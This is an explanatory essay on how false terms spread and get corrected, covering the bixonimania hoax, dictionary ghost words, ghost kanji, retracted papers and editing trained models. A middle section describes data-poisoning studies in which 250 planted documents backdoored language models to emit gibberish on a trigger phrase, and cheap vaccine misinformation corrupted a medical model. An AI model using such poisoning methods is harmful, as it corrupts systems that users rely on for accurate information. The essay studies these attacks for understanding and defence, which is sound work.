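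None of the 250 patients had a diagnosis of bixonimania, and the study's measurements would have been the same without that sentence. The authors seem to have wanted support for a finding about screens and taken it from the preprint's title. The journal, *Cureus*, uses peer review, so at least one outside reviewer should also have seen the sentence. Osmanovic Thunström hopes that reviewers elsewhere stopped other papers from citing the preprints, but she points out that nobody would know if they had.

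*Cureus* retracted the study on 30 March 2026, sixteen months after publishing it. *Nature* reported on the experiment on 7 April. Three days later, the preprint server withdrew *Bixonimania* because of "fabricated and non-authentic content that does not represent valid scientific research". The preprint had been online for 23 months, and the fabrication had been fairly obvious throughout. The server now gives the reason for withdrawal on the preprint's page, so a reader who follows the citation in an old copy of the *Cureus* study will find a warning.

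### Learned or looked up

In April 2024, according to Smithsonian magazine's summary of *Nature*'s report, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive exposure to blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit it. Osmanovic Thunström describes the experiment mainly as a demonstration of how language models are trained. She planted the word where Common Crawl would collect it, and was surprised by how much influence the preprints had.

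The dates make training an unlikely explanation for those early answers. The server put *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* online on 26 April 2024, so it was public for at most five days in April. The lamp trial did not appear until 6 May. Developers collect training text months before they release a model, and even the blog posts were only weeks old. If the planted pages shaped the April answers, the chatbots probably found them by searching the web.

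A third possibility is that a chatbot neither learned about the disease nor looked it up. Asking "What is bixonimania?" implies that the disease exists, and a model may answer as if it does. A model could have made up everything in Copilot's sentence. Gemini's is better evidence of a lookup because it gives the cause the team had invented. But some of the questions were about discolored eyelids and blue light, and a question like that would have supplied the cause.

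To separate these explanations, a researcher could put the same questions to a chatbot with its web search switched off, and could also ask about another made-up disease that nobody had posted online. If the chatbot described that disease as intriguing and rare too, its answer about bixonimania would not show that it had used the planted pages. The false prevalence works like a trap entry, because a chatbot that gives the figure of 1 in 90,000 people almost certainly got it from the preprint or a copy of it.

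Chatbots were still suggesting the disease in 2025, but this is harder to explain because developers had by then released models whose training text could have included the preprints and the *Cureus* study. Osmanovic Thunström believes the study made matters worse because a peer-reviewed journal now mentioned the name. The study could plausibly have had this effect through both training and search, but she describes no measurement from before and after its publication.

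Several chatbots began giving correct answers after *Nature*'s article. Such a quick change again suggests that the chatbots were looking the name up, since a search would now return news stories about a hoax. The correct answers do not show that the models themselves had changed.

### How few documents are enough

A chatbot that searches the web may repeat a false claim after finding it on just one page. Google's AI once advised people to put glue on pizza, which 404 Media traced to a single joke on Reddit. The AI probably found the joke through search, since the feature summarized search results, although Freethink's account of the episode presents it as a training data problem.

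The effect of a few false pages on a search depends on how many other pages match the query. Suppose, to use invented figures, that four pages mention a false disease and 40,000 pages discuss pink eyelids. A search for the disease by name returns only those four pages, so everything the chatbot reads is false. If the chatbot instead picked ten pages at random from all those about pink eyelids, it would have about one chance in a thousand of seeing any of the four. Real search engines rank pages rather than pick them at random, but a search for the disease by name is still more likely to return the false pages than a search for pink eyelids.

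Osmanovic Thunström's own tests went much like this. When she described pink eyelids without naming the disease, the chatbot first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. It suggested bixonimania only after her answers had ruled those out and she had mentioned long hours in front of a screen.

Training works differently, because a model has to retain something from a tiny part of an enormous text. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a certain share of that text, which would make larger models harder to corrupt. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). To make the models write gibberish whenever an unusual trigger phrase appeared, they added documents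 to the training text that contained the phrase followed by gibberish.

With 100 such documents the attack was unreliable, but 250 were enough at every model size. The largest model was trained on more than twenty times as much text as the smallest, and the extra text did not protect it. This makes sense because none of it contained the trigger, so none of it taught the model to respond to the trigger differently. The same applies to a fabricated term such as bixonimania. If a developer adds a billion pages on medicine that never mention the term, those pages do not contradict what the model learned from the planted ones.

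The comparison is limited because writing gibberish after a trigger is a simpler behavior than describing a disease, and the documents repeated it in a very regular form. The models were also much smaller than those behind the main chatbots. The figure of 250 is better read as evidence that the number of documents needed can be small and need not grow with the training text than as a threshold every false term has to pass.

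Subjects that people already write about are harder to corrupt, though not safe. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) replaced one million of the 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words) in a model's training text with false claims about vaccines. This took about 2,000 articles, which cost five dollars to generate, and the resulting model produced 4.8 percent more harmful content. They used eight times as many documents as Souly and colleagues needed and got a much smaller change, as one would expect when the training text also contains accurate information on the subject. But the two studies measured different things in different models, so the contrast is only suggestive.

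GPT-3 may have learned "vegetative electron microscopy" from even fewer documents. The only known sources from before its release are the two scanned papers and the two Iranian ones. Websites may have held many copies of each, so the phrase could have appeared in the training data far more than four times. GPT-3's task was also easier than that of the models in the poisoning experiments, because Snoswell and colleagues supplied the words leading up to the error, and the only known continuation of that passage was the faulty one.

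Language models can also add to the number of documents that contain a false term. Developers now train new models partly on text that older ones wrote, and Freethink points out that an error in that text can pass from one model to the next. François Chollet, an AI researcher who had no part in the Queensland work, told Freethink that he expected this to cause more and more problems. If a model writes a false term into a thousand training documents, nobody outside the company can see them.

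Exposing a false term gives later models text that says it is false. People have now written a good deal about both terms, mostly to explain that they are false. Wikipedia's article on bixonimania presents it as a fake disease, much as Annandale's entry presented *abacot* as a mistake. In the training data of a model trained in late 2026, these explanations would appear far more often than the original papers. If that model calls bixonimania a hoax, it may have learned the published answer, so the result would be poor evidence that it could recognize a false term that nobody has exposed. To test that, a researcher would have to invent another disease and keep journalists from writing about it until the test was over.

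## How editors have found false entries

Osmanovic Thunström knew that bixonimania was false because she had invented it. Editors who suspect an entry usually cannot ask an inventor, so they work from documents. James Murray and his contemporaries used several of the methods that dictionary editors still rely on.

### Tracing a word back through its copies

An editor traces a suspect word from the latest dictionary back through each earlier source until they find it in ordinary use or find a different word in its place. Murray did this with *abacot*. By his time many reference works had listed it, including, according to World Wide Words' *Abacot*, the first edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and Noah Webster's dictionary of 1828. The most helpful was Henry Spelman's glossary, which cited Holinshed's *Chronicles* by page, column and line. Murray could then move from dictionaries to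 histories and compare their wording.

| Year | Work | Form of the word |
|---|---|---|
| 1494 | Fabyan's chronicle | bycoket |
| 1548 | Hall's chronicle | abococked (*abococket* in the 1550 edition) |
| 1568 | Grafton's chronicle | abococket |
| 1577 | Holinshed's *Chronicles* | abococke |
| 1587 | Holinshed, edited by Abraham Fleming | abacot |
| 1664 | Spelman's glossary | abacot |
| 1721 | Bailey's dictionary | abacot |

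Somebody had joined the article to the noun, turning "a bicocket" into "abococket". Later writers shortened the word until it no longer resembled the original. There is good evidence for the bycocket, a cap with a peak in front and behind, in sources that were not copied from dictionaries. Household accounts of 1464 mention the man who brought one, and a document of 1513 lists one with a suit of armor.

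The search also explained the odd definition. The chroniclers were describing one particular hat, which had two gold crowns on it and which Henry VI lost to his pursuers in 1464. Bailey turned this into a cap "made like a double Crown" that the kings of England used to wear. In his entry for *bycocket*, Murray points out that the crowns were not part of the ordinary cap. William Walsh, in a passage that Pearce reprints, overcorrected by declaring that neither the word nor the thing had ever existed, though at least Henry's hat seems to have been real.

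This method depends on old editions surviving and on someone along the way having named a source. If Spelman had left out his reference, Murray would have had to guess which chronicle to check. Tracing also shows only where a word came from, not whether people have since started using it. In February 1882 Murray wrote of *abacot* in the *Athenaeum*, "There is not, never was, such a word". But William Bennett had already put an "abacot, or cap of state" on a character's head in an 1822 novel, and in 1859 the journalist George Augustus Sala had written of a chandelier's "crystal abacot".

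When the OED's editors revised the entry in December 2011, they gave 13 citations dated from 1548 to 1951 and dropped Murray's comment. Merriam's dictionaries have also changed their treatment of *abacot*. Pearce found it as a misspelling in the 1909 edition and missing from the 1934 edition. Webster's Third of 1961 lists it as a variant, according to the usage note in Weblio's entry, which is copied from Wiktionary.

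Murray was right about the sixteenth century, as the OED's revisers are about the nineteenth. Bennett and Sala probably learned the word, directly or indirectly, from reference works, so their use of it doesn't show that the compilers were right to copy it. Readers of Bennett's novel may still need to look it up.

### Going back to the manuscript

Comparing a printed text with the author's manuscript can show at once that a word is a misprint. Wheatley reports that *morse* in Scott's *The Monastery* was plainly *nurse* in the manuscript. Both of the readers who had written to *Notes and Queries* about *morse* had made sense of it. One derived it from the Old French *amorce*, the powder for a musket's touchhole, so that the character was priming his thoughts of slaughter. The other derived it from the Latin *mordere*, to bite, so that he was gnawing on them.

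Each etymology suited the sentence and rested on a genuine foreign word, but they couldn't both be right. A learned reader with French, Latin and several centuries of spelling to choose from can find an origin for almost any short string of letters, so a plausible etymology doesn't show that anyone used the word. The publisher Canongate once campaigned for *The Chambers Dictionary* to include *eunoia*, from the Greek for "beautiful thinking". World Wide Words reports that Mary O'Neill of Chambers replied that a plausible etymology was not enough, and that the dictionary needed evidence of use by a range of people over a reasonable period.

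*Momblishness* is a similar case. Someone had explained it as "muttering talk", no doubt because it sounds like *mumble*. According to *Ghost Words That Are Haunting The Dictionary*, an article on Dictionary.com, the OED attributes it to a scribe who garbled the plural of a French name for the forget-me-not.

Checking other editions can help when there is no manuscript. The OED once had an entry for *reciprocalty* based on a single quotation. Goodland notes in *OED Online's Single-Quotation Entries* that the revised dictionary explains the word as a compositor's error for "reciprocall tye" in Robert Burton's *Anatomy of Melancholy*. The error appears in the second through sixth editions, published between 1624 and 1651, so comparing only those five would not have revealed it.

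Checking a word against the manuscript requires someone who knows the handwriting of the period. In his edition of *Piers Plowman*, Whitaker printed that Christ "polede for man", which seemed to show a verb *polien*. The medieval word was *tholede*, "suffered", and Whitaker had misread the old letter thorn (þ), which stands for *th*, as a *p*. Even when the manuscript is read correctly, the check can't catch a slip that the author made.

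It is also slow. The editors of the DMLBS, a dictionary of medieval Latin from British sources, use printed editions where good ones exist and consult manuscripts when they have to. They check documents themselves in the National Archives, the British Library, and the libraries of Oxford and Cambridge. For more distant collections, such as the cathedral archives at York and Durham, they depend on local archivists to check for them.

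### Requiring evidence of use

Editors trace a word or check manuscripts when somebody already suspects the word is false, but a rule that every entry must have evidence of use also covers words that nobody suspects. The OED's founders intended to base its definitions on dated quotations, which show who used a word, when and in what context.

The OED's early editors did not always follow this principle. *Dictionaries*, part of the research website Examining the OED, reports that the first edition took 769 definitions from Samuel Johnson's 1755 dictionary. It included *besputter*, *carrotiness* and *carcelage* solely on the evidence of Johnson and other dictionaries. Editors revised the entry for *agroten*, "to surfeit", in 2012, but as of September 2020 its only example still came from an English-Latin dictionary of 1440. Web searches found little or no sign of these words outside dictionaries.

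Quotations can also be wrong. An early twentieth-century proof of the OED's entry for *glare* included a sentence about a "Cairbow" that squats on its haunches and slides along the ice. The animal was a caribou. If a reader had copied that sentence onto a slip for the letter C, *cairbow* would have had a real context, a clear meaning and a source.

The criteria for inclusion in Wiktionary, a dictionary edited by volunteers, require that a word be in "clearly widespread use" or that editors find at least three independent uses spanning at least a year. Each of those uses must convey the word's meaning and appear in a durably archived medium. Some languages have different requirements. Entries in other dictionaries don't count as uses. A guide on Wiktionary explains that they only report that people use a word, and that dictionary editors have been known to make words up.

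*Carcelage* would fail the test on the existing evidence, however many dictionaries list it. *Abacot* comes closer to passing. Wiktionary's entry for it quotes Bennett's novel of 1822 and Wheatley's *Literary Blunders* of 1893. Bennett used the word for something on a man's head, but Wheatley was only discussing it as a mistake, so his sentence shouldn't count. Sala's use of the word for a chandelier brings the total to two, one short of the three required, although there may well be a third among the OED's 13 citations.

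The name "Brazilian aardvark" would probably pass the rule because newspapers and university presses printed it. A dictionary that records what people write could fairly include it. The rule is designed to catch words that nobody uses, and it doesn't establish whether a word began as a joke or whether zoologists recognize it. An encyclopedia entry on what an animal is called therefore needs more evidence.

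### What it costs to revise old entries

It is much easier to apply a standard of evidence to new entries than to those already in print. Since 2000, editors have been reviewing the whole OED for its third edition, looking for earlier, later and better quotations. According to Jenkins Law Library's guide to the dictionary, bibliographical editors also recheck the text and date of each citation.

By December 2019, 52 percent of the Oxford English Dictionary's entries were new or revised, up from 50.4 percent a year earlier, according to The Life of Words' *OED3 Revision, Revised for 2020* (2019). At that rate the rest would take another thirty years. Counting entries understates progress, because revised entries tend to be about twice as long as the old ones and already made up two-thirds of the text in 2018. But revising one entry doesn't make errors in the unrevised ones easier to find.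 The dictionary has more than 500,000 entries and 3.5 million quotations. The March 2026 quarterly update included more than 950 revised senses, according to Oxford University Press' *10 highlights from the March 2026 Oxford English Dictionary update* (2026).

Thorough revision can delay simple corrections. The OED's editors used to revise every part of an entry before publishing any of it. In a statement reproduced in Languagehat's *OED Milestones*, they acknowledged that this delayed important corrections, and announced that they would also make "spot-corrections" to inaccurate entries. This seems sensible, since an editor can remove a quotation with the wrong date without writing a new history of the word's pronunciation.

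### Blank fields as alarms

A dictionary entry has standard parts, so a missing one is easy to notice. An editor discovered *dord* because its entry had no etymology. An editor or a program can quickly list every entry with an empty field, and doing so requires no knowledge of the words.

Its weakness is that many real words have unknown origins. Goodland's figures cover the 10,443 OED headwords from R to REZ. Etymologies were "unknown" or "uncertain" for 2.3 percent of all these entries, but for 7.6 percent of the 548 with only one quotation, which have the least evidence behind them.

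The gap suggests that a missing origin is a useful sign of weak evidence, but it looks less useful in absolute numbers. The section has 241 words of unknown or uncertain origin, and only 42 of them have a single quotation. An editor who investigated all 241 would spend about five-sixths of the effort on words with more than one quotation, and would miss the other 506 single-quotation entries because somebody had supplied an origin for them.

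The label "origin unknown" usually means that an etymologist looked and found no answer, whereas the blank etymology at *dord* meant that the etymologist had probably never seen the slip. This check is more useful if a dictionary's editors record whether an etymologist has looked for the word's origin.

### Readers outside the office

Readers can supply knowledge that editors lack, at almost no cost to the publisher. *Notes and Queries* served this purpose in the nineteenth century. It printed the two mistaken etymologies of *morse*, but it also printed a note in which Murray advised owners of Jamieson's Scottish dictionary to strike out the entry for *cietezour*. In the same note he warned that "ciffy Cynthus", in some editions of a poem by Michael Drayton, was a misprint for "cliffy", and said this might save people from looking the word up needlessly.

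Readers now report errors in scientific papers in a similar way on PubPeer, but they have little power to get the papers corrected or retracted. After a chemist commented there on the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" in a paper, Springer Nature took more than a year to retract it.

Even welcome reports can wait a long time. Volunteers on the Shakespeare's World project sent the OED evidence about "taffety tarts" and "farts of Portugal". In a post reproduced in Examining the OED's *OED3 quotation collection*, Philip Durkin, the dictionary's deputy chief editor, explained that editors might thank volunteers enthusiastically for such finds but not add them until they revised the whole entry. A commenter at Languagehat wrote that the OED dated its earliest quotation for *Hoosier*, a person from Indiana, to 1826, although specialists had long known that the quotation came from 1846 and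 that there were genuine uses from 1831.

The errors readers catch depend on what they happen to know and read. People from Indiana care about *Hoosier*, but editors may never get a letter about a word that nobody cares about. Someone also has to sort the good letters from the bad, and a writer's confidence doesn't show which are right, since the correspondent who thought *morse* could not be a misprint was as confident as Murray.

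### Real words that look false

Strict checks also reject real words. *Astroscopy* looked like a typical ghost word. The OED's first edition had taken it from Johnson without any other evidence, and the second edition kept it unchanged. But when editors revised the entry in March 2012, they found a use in an ordinary text from more than a century before Johnson, and occasional later uses. Deleting the entry before then would have seemed reasonable.

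Revisers often found more quotations for words that had only one. In the section that Goodland studied, the OED's 1989 edition and an earlier supplement had 1,410 entries with a single quotation. Only 456 of these remained after revision, and Goodland attributes the 68 percent fall to further quotations that editors had found. A few, like *reciprocalty*, dropped out for other reasons. Even so, deleting every word with one quotation would have removed several hundred real words from a small part of the alphabet. The revisers found the further quotations because, unlike Murray's staff, they could search collections of early printed books, literature and newspapers electronically.

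Failing to find a word is stronger evidence that it is false if the search would probably have found a real word. Suppose an editor has 100 suspect words, of which 90 are real and 10 are false, and nobody has ever used the false ones. A search that finds 90 percent of real words will confirm 81 and leave 19, of which 9 are real. If the editor deletes all 19, almost half of the deletions will be mistakes. A search that finds only 30 percent of real words will leave 73, of which 63 are real.

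Some kinds of word are especially hard to find in print. Of the 548 single-quotation entries, 24 have a Scottish label, and Goodland suggests that people in some places may have known such words well but rarely written them down. Technical terms may have been common in a workshop or laboratory without reaching a published book. About 157 of the entries come from poetry, where writers often made up a word to fit the rhyme or meter. Those words had a meaning and at least one user, so Skeat would not have called them ghost words. Goodland is most suspicious of the 25 or so entries that came from older dictionaries and reference works. Many are long words formed from Latin, and Goodland thinks the early lexicographers may have invented some of them.

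A word known only from an old dictionary may still be genuine. Jürgen Schäfer showed in 1987 that early English dictionaries had drawn on glossaries to literary works, so some of their strangest words had appeared in real texts. An editor who assumed that the compilers only copied from one another would have stopped looking for those texts too soon.

Editors can also be inconsistent. The Life of Words' *Acrasial Philogamy* discusses the OED's quotation for *corundic*, which comes from a sentence that lists seven terms for the hardness of minerals. The same list includes *gypsic*, *felsparic* and *crystalic*, but the OED has no entries for them, and there is no obvious reason to include *corundic* and leave them out.

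Editors can best avoid rejecting a genuine word by postponing the decision. If the OED's editors find only one example of a new word, they may leave it out of the dictionary but keep the example on file in case others turn up. Examining the OED's *Seward and hapax legomena* (2010) asks whether lexicographers can ever be sure that wider reading would not produce a second example. They can't be sure, which is a good reason to keep the first one. For a word already in the dictionary, an editor can give the single source and let readers judge it.

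Starting as a mistake is not enough reason to reject a word either. Wheatley points out that *apron* was once *napron* and *adder* was *nadder*, until people attached the *n* to the article. According to the Dictionary.com article, *syllabus* probably began as a misprint of a Greek word in Cicero's letters. These words started in much the same way as *abacot*, but so many people have used them since that removing them would be absurd.

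### Estimating what two audits missed

If two people check a dictionary separately, the overlap between their lists of false entries gives an estimate of how many they both missed. The mathematician G. Pólya described this method for misprints in *Probabilities in Proofreading* (1976). Demographers had used the same estimate for births and deaths since a 1949 paper, according to Cut the Knot's *Proofreading Example*.

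Suppose the first audit finds 40 false entries and the second finds 30, with 12 on both lists. The first audit caught 12 of the 30 that the second one found, or 40 percent. If it also caught 40 percent of all the false entries, its 40 finds imply a total of 100. In general, if the audits find A and B errors and have C in common, the estimated total is

A × B / C = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100.

Together the audits found 40 + 30 − 12, or 58 different errors, so about 42 remain. Weisstein, in *Proofreading Mistakes*, gives a formula for this number directly:

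(A − C) × (B − C) / C = 28 × 18 / 12 = 42.

The result is approximate and sensitive to the overlap. With 10 errors in common instead of 12, the estimated total would be 120, and with 15 it would be 80. If the audits had none in common, the formula would divide by zero and give no answer. False positives also distort the estimate. If 5 of the first audit's 40 finds were genuine entries that the second audit correctly left alone, the total should be 35 × 30 / 12, or about 88.

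More seriously, the method assumes that every error is equally easy to find. Tierney (1983) warned in *The hazards of optimal proofreading* that conclusions based on this assumption can be extremely misleading. *Confidence in Page Algorithm*, published by Distributed Proofreaders, a volunteer project that checks digitized books, notes that Pólya's formula gives too low a figure when some errors are harder to spot than others.

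Suppose a dictionary has 200 false entries, of which half look odd and half look ordinary. Two audits each find 60 percent of the odd ones and 10 percent of the ordinary ones, or 70 errors. About 36 odd entries and 1 ordinary entry will turn up in both audits. The formula gives 70 × 70 / 37, or about 132 errors in total, with 29 still to find. The true number left is 97, of which 81 look ordinary.

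The estimate is too low because the two audits so often find the same odd entries. This overlap makes both audits look thorough, and the ordinary false entries hardly affect it. Another 100 false entries that neither audit could detect would leave all three counts unchanged.

Two editors with the same training and databases are likely to miss the same false entries, which makes the estimate too low. Choosing auditors who work differently should help, for example one who checks quotations against manuscripts and one who asks specialists about the meanings. But if each method finds only its own kind of mistake, the overlap will be small and the estimate too high. An editor can test for blind spots by adding known false entries to a working copy, including dull ones with plausible etymologies, and counting how many of each kind the auditors find.

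## What remains after an entry has been corrected

An error can persist after one person has detected it, because the owner of each copy still has to hear about it, accept that it is an error and correct it. Merriam's editors found *dord* in 1939 and may have taken eight more years to remove it from the dictionary. When Topaz and colleagues did their *Lancet* audit, almost none of the affected papers carried a correction.

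Wikipedia's citations of retracted papers show detection and correction as separate steps, because a program does much of the detecting. RetractionBot adds a notice to an article's reference list when the article cites a retracted paper. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) counted a citation as corrected only if an editor had removed it or put a warning in the text, since many readers never look at the reference list. By that standard, 71.6 percent of the 1,181 citations needed repair at first, including 20.1 percent that editors had added after the retraction without a warning. Editors tended to repair a citation sooner if the bot had flagged it, but a person still had to read the sentence and decide what to do with it. Editors were slower to repair citations of papers that many scientists had cited, perhaps because such papers seem too authoritative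 to challenge.

### Characters that a standard cannot delete

A character standard gives each character a number, and a text file stores the numbers. In 1978 the Japanese government issued the standard now known as JIS X 0208, which covers 6,355 kanji, the Chinese characters of written Japanese. People then noticed that some of these kanji were in no dictionary and had no known meaning. These kanji became known as *yūrei moji*, or ghost characters, by analogy with ghost words.

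The compilers had worked from four lists, including a directory of Japan's administrative districts and a life insurer's table of surnames. For each character, they recorded at most the list it came from. McCann (2018), in *A Spectre is Haunting Unicode*, points out that this was little help, since the directory's latest edition has seven volumes of about nine hundred pages each.

Hiroyuki Sasahara, a linguist at Japan's national language institute, investigated the doubtful characters for the standard's 1997 revision. The directory was loose-leaf, and its publisher replaced sheets every month. *字体に生じる偶然の一致* (1997) explains how he reconstructed the November 1972 edition from about 40,000 pages of discarded sheets. Many of the doubtful characters were genuine and came from the names of small places, so deleting every character missing from the dictionaries would have left some villages unable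 to type their names.

Twelve characters still had no confirmed source. An intermediate list had credited seven of them, along with three others, to the directory, which did not contain them. Sasahara's paper explains all ten. Clerks had copied the characters by hand from the directory to one list and from that list to another, and Sasahara concludes that they changed some in the process.

The character 妛 arose from a misread paste-up. The compilers needed a character from a place name, with 山 (mountain) above 女 (woman), but could not print it as a single character. They printed the two parts separately, cut them out, pasted them together and copied the sheet. The edge of the paper left a line on the copy, and someone mistook it for a stroke.

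A miscopied character could also keep the real one out of the standard. A rare character in the name of Nudejima, a district of the city of Maebashi, lost one of its parts in copying and became 椦. The standard included 椦, which nobody needed, but lacked the real character until a supplementary standard added it in 1990.

Only 彁 has neither a clear source nor an older example. McCann thinks that someone most likely misread 彊. Jim Breen discussed the character with members of the standards committee in 2000 and 2001. In a comment on Language Log's *Spectral Sinographs* (2018), he recalls that they generally thought someone had written a squiggle to the left of 哥 and a later reader had taken it for 弓, a common element in kanji. A newspaper archive once recorded a faded 彊 from 1923 as 彁, which shows how easily people or programs can confuse the two, but not that the compilers did. While the error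 remained, a search of the archive would have seemed to show the ghost character in use 55 years before the standard created it.

The directory caused a similar problem. It had correctly printed 祢 in the name of a place in Tottori, and clerks had miscopied 祢 as 袮. A later sheet of the same directory printed the ghost character 袮 in that name, probably because the printers were by then choosing characters from the standard. An update in September 1993 restored 祢. Anyone who had consulted the wrong sheet would have thought they had found the missing source for 袮 and stopped looking.

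Sasahara also searched older literature for the ten miscopied shapes and found all of them in texts unconnected with the 1978 lists. Six were older miswritings or variants of the same character, and eight matched a different character (four did both). Kanji are built from a limited stock of parts, so a copying error is quite likely to produce a shape that someone has already written. A match in an old book is therefore weak evidence that a compiler took the character from that book.

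Deleting a mistaken character is harder to justify when it coincides with a real one. The Japanese 閠 seems to be a mistake for 閏, but Chinese scribes had long written 閠 as a variant of 閏. Unicode, the international standard that nearly all computers use, gives the Japanese and Chinese characters the same number, so removing one would remove both.

Unicode would not remove 妛 (U+599B) anyway. Under the Unicode Consortium's *Stability Policy for the Unicode Standard*, "Once a character is encoded, it will not be moved or removed." The rule has applied since version 2.0 and lets software rely on each version containing every character in the one before. Reassigning U+599B to a more useful character would silently change the text of every file that contained 妛. The consortium can deprecate a character, which formally discourages its use, but a 2025 committee paper describes this as a "blunt edged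 sword of last resort". Character names are just as permanent, so if one is wrong, the consortium can only add a note or an official alias.

### Flying monkeys on other people's websites

Wikipedia's license allows anyone to republish its articles, and many websites, known as mirrors, do so automatically. A mirror that copied an article before Wikipedia's editors deleted it may keep the copy for years.

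On 1 January 2005 someone without an account started a Wikipedia article on the *hsigo*, supposedly a flying monkey from Chinese mythology with a human face, a bird's wings and a dog's tail. The article was short and had only about a dozen views a day. *Hsigo, the imaginary flying monkeys of Chinese mythology* (2013), a Language Log post by Victor Mair, a scholar of Chinese, reported that by October 2013 a web search found thousands of references and hundreds of pictures. One online shop was selling a hsigo "spell" for $25. An editor Mair knew was trying to remove the Wikipedia article as a first step toward clearing the creature from the web.

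In the older system of romanization, *hsigo* cannot spell any Chinese word, but *hsiao* can, and old Chinese texts give that name to a long-armed ape and to a bird with four wings. Mair attributed the change from *hsiao* to *hsigo* to character-recognition software that had misread a scanned page. His readers then found *hsigo* in J. C. Cooper's *Symbolic and Mythological Animals*, a printed book from 1992. A person's misreading or a printer's error better explains the spelling in a book of that date. Because the book predates Wikipedia, Wikipedia spread the word but did not create it.

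The article's only reference, which an editor added in December 2012, was also a book. The editor, embarrassed, later commented on Mair's post and resolved to check even book sources more closely. Adding a source was reasonable, but it made the article harder to remove.

Another commenter had corrected *pteromerhanophobia*, a name for the fear of flying, in Wikipedia's article on that fear. The word was probably a misspelling of *pteromechanophobia*, from Greek roots for wing and machine, and had stood for six years. After the correction, Google still offered to change the sensible spelling into the wrong one. The owner of a single page could not have fixed this, because a search engine's suggestions depend on text from many pages and users.

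### Citing a paper after its retraction

Each retraction has a date and a public notice, so researchers can measure how well the correction spreads. Unlike a fabricated term, a retracted paper really exists, but anyone who cites it without noting the retraction is passing on work that its publisher has withdrawn.

Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, drew a random sample of papers that had been retracted at least two years earlier. Of the 397 he could trace, 212 (53 percent) were cited a year or more after retraction. The one-year gap matters because an article submitted before a retraction may be published after it. The 2,210 citations were spread very unevenly, with a median of one per paper and 637 to a single paper.

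Studies of particular fields report higher shares, partly because they leave out uncited papers. *Analysis of Retractions in Nursing from Publications Between 2000 and 2024* gives 234 of 388 cited papers, or 60 percent. *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted*, a review of papers about molecules that might indicate disease, gives 621 of 792, or 78 percent.

In the microRNA review, 30 percent of the cited papers had more citations after retraction than before, and the review suggests from its results that retraction did not reduce citation. That comparison is weak because a paper retracted a year after it appeared has had one year to gather citations beforehand and perhaps ten since. A better method is to compare retracted papers with similar ones that were never withdrawn. *Retracted Citations and Self-citations in Retracted Publications* (2025) cites work by Kühberger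 and colleagues that did this and found about 60 percent fewer citations for the retracted papers, so retraction evidently reduces citation but does not stop it.

Authors who cite a retracted paper seldom mention the retraction. The best large count is still Hsiao and Schneider's from 2021, quoted in *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions* (2026). In PubMed Central articles, only 5.4 percent of the passages that cited a paper after its retraction acknowledged the retraction. In another sample of 358 such citations, 92 percent treated the paper as legitimate. The share that mention the retraction has been rising, according to *Retracted Citations and Self-citations in Retracted Publications*, so the figure for new articles may be somewhat higher than 5.4 percent.

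It is easy to check whether a paper has been retracted. OpenAlex, the free catalogue that Gracia used, marked 392 of the 397 papers in his study as retracted. But Simkin and Roychowdhury concluded that most authors copy references from other papers, and an author who does this never opens the record that contains the warning.

An invented reference is harder to flag than a retracted paper, because it has no publisher to retract it and no catalogue record that could carry a warning. An editor can correct each paper that cites it, but a reader who sees the title elsewhere and searches for it will find nothing, as also happens with many genuine old reports.

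### Taking a term out of a trained model

Corrections often fail to reach the text that developers use to train language models. Gracia estimated that peS2o, a public collection of scientific papers for training, contains about 12,200 retracted papers. For 79 percent of them, nothing in the collection mentions the retraction. In a collection of European Union laws, 1,989 of the 2,082 official corrections he could test were missing, and the text still had the original errors.

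A developer can remove a false term from the training text before training a model, but this doesn't change existing models. The simplest filter deletes every document that contains the term. Snoswell and colleagues note that a filter for "vegetative electron microscopy" would also delete their own article explaining the mistake. If, hypothetically, 20 documents used the phrase as if it were real and 200 explained that it is nonsense, the filter would delete all 220. A model trained on the remaining text would be less likely to produce the phrase unprompted, but it would also lack the explanations that could have taught it to tell a user who asks that the phrase is a scanning error.

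A more careful filter would keep the 200 explanations, but a program or a person would have to judge how each document uses the phrase. Filters also miss copies of the phrase that contain a line break or a misread letter. A model can still reproduce the phrase even when a search finds no copies in its training data, as the experiments with Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 showed.

Filtering a false term out of the training text helps only if the developer then trains a new model, which means setting all its internal numbers afresh. Retraining is the most thorough method and by far the most expensive, so nobody is likely to do it for one false word. In practice, a company would make the correction when it trains the next model it had already planned. The term can still come back if the new training text includes pages that an older model wrote or papers published since the filtering.

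It is hard to predict how correcting a text would affect models trained on it. Gracia compared a model given extra training on legal texts, including the uncorrected laws, with the model it was built from. He had expected the legal model to select the errors more often, but it selected them in 53.0 percent of pairs, compared with 54.6 percent for the original model. An error in the training text can evidently have no measurable effect, especially if it appears only once or twice.

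Editing and unlearning alter an existing model and take much less computation than retraining. In editing, a program finds internal numbers that strongly affect the answer to a particular question and adjusts them until a different answer becomes more probable. In unlearning, the developer trains the model a little further to make the unwanted text less probable, usually including ordinary text in the training so that the model keeps its other abilities.

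Neither method deletes a record, because there is none, so the developer can judge success only by prompting the model. A model that no longer mentions "vegetative electron microscopy" when answering a plain question might still produce it when completing half a sentence from the 1950s papers, and later training might make the phrase probable again. If the developer makes "vegetative" very improbable before "electron microscopy", the model may also have trouble writing an accurate explanation of the error. Snoswell and colleagues tested models as released, and Gracia tested corrections in the prompt, so neither study shows how well editing or unlearning would work on a fabricated term.

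The last method adds the correction to the model's input along with the question, without changing the model's parameters. Gracia tested it on 59 passages of EU law whose meaning had been changed by corrections. Given no documents, five models often produced neither the original nor the corrected version. When they did produce one, it was the uncorrected version 45 percent of the time, which is close to chance.

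He then showed the models both versions and asked which one applied. They picked the corrected version 53 percent of the time, and naming the law it came from made no difference. The four larger models mostly chose whichever passage came second. When each passage carried its date and a label saying whether it was the original or the correction, those four were right 99 to 100 percent of the time, while the smallest model was right only 65 percent of the time.

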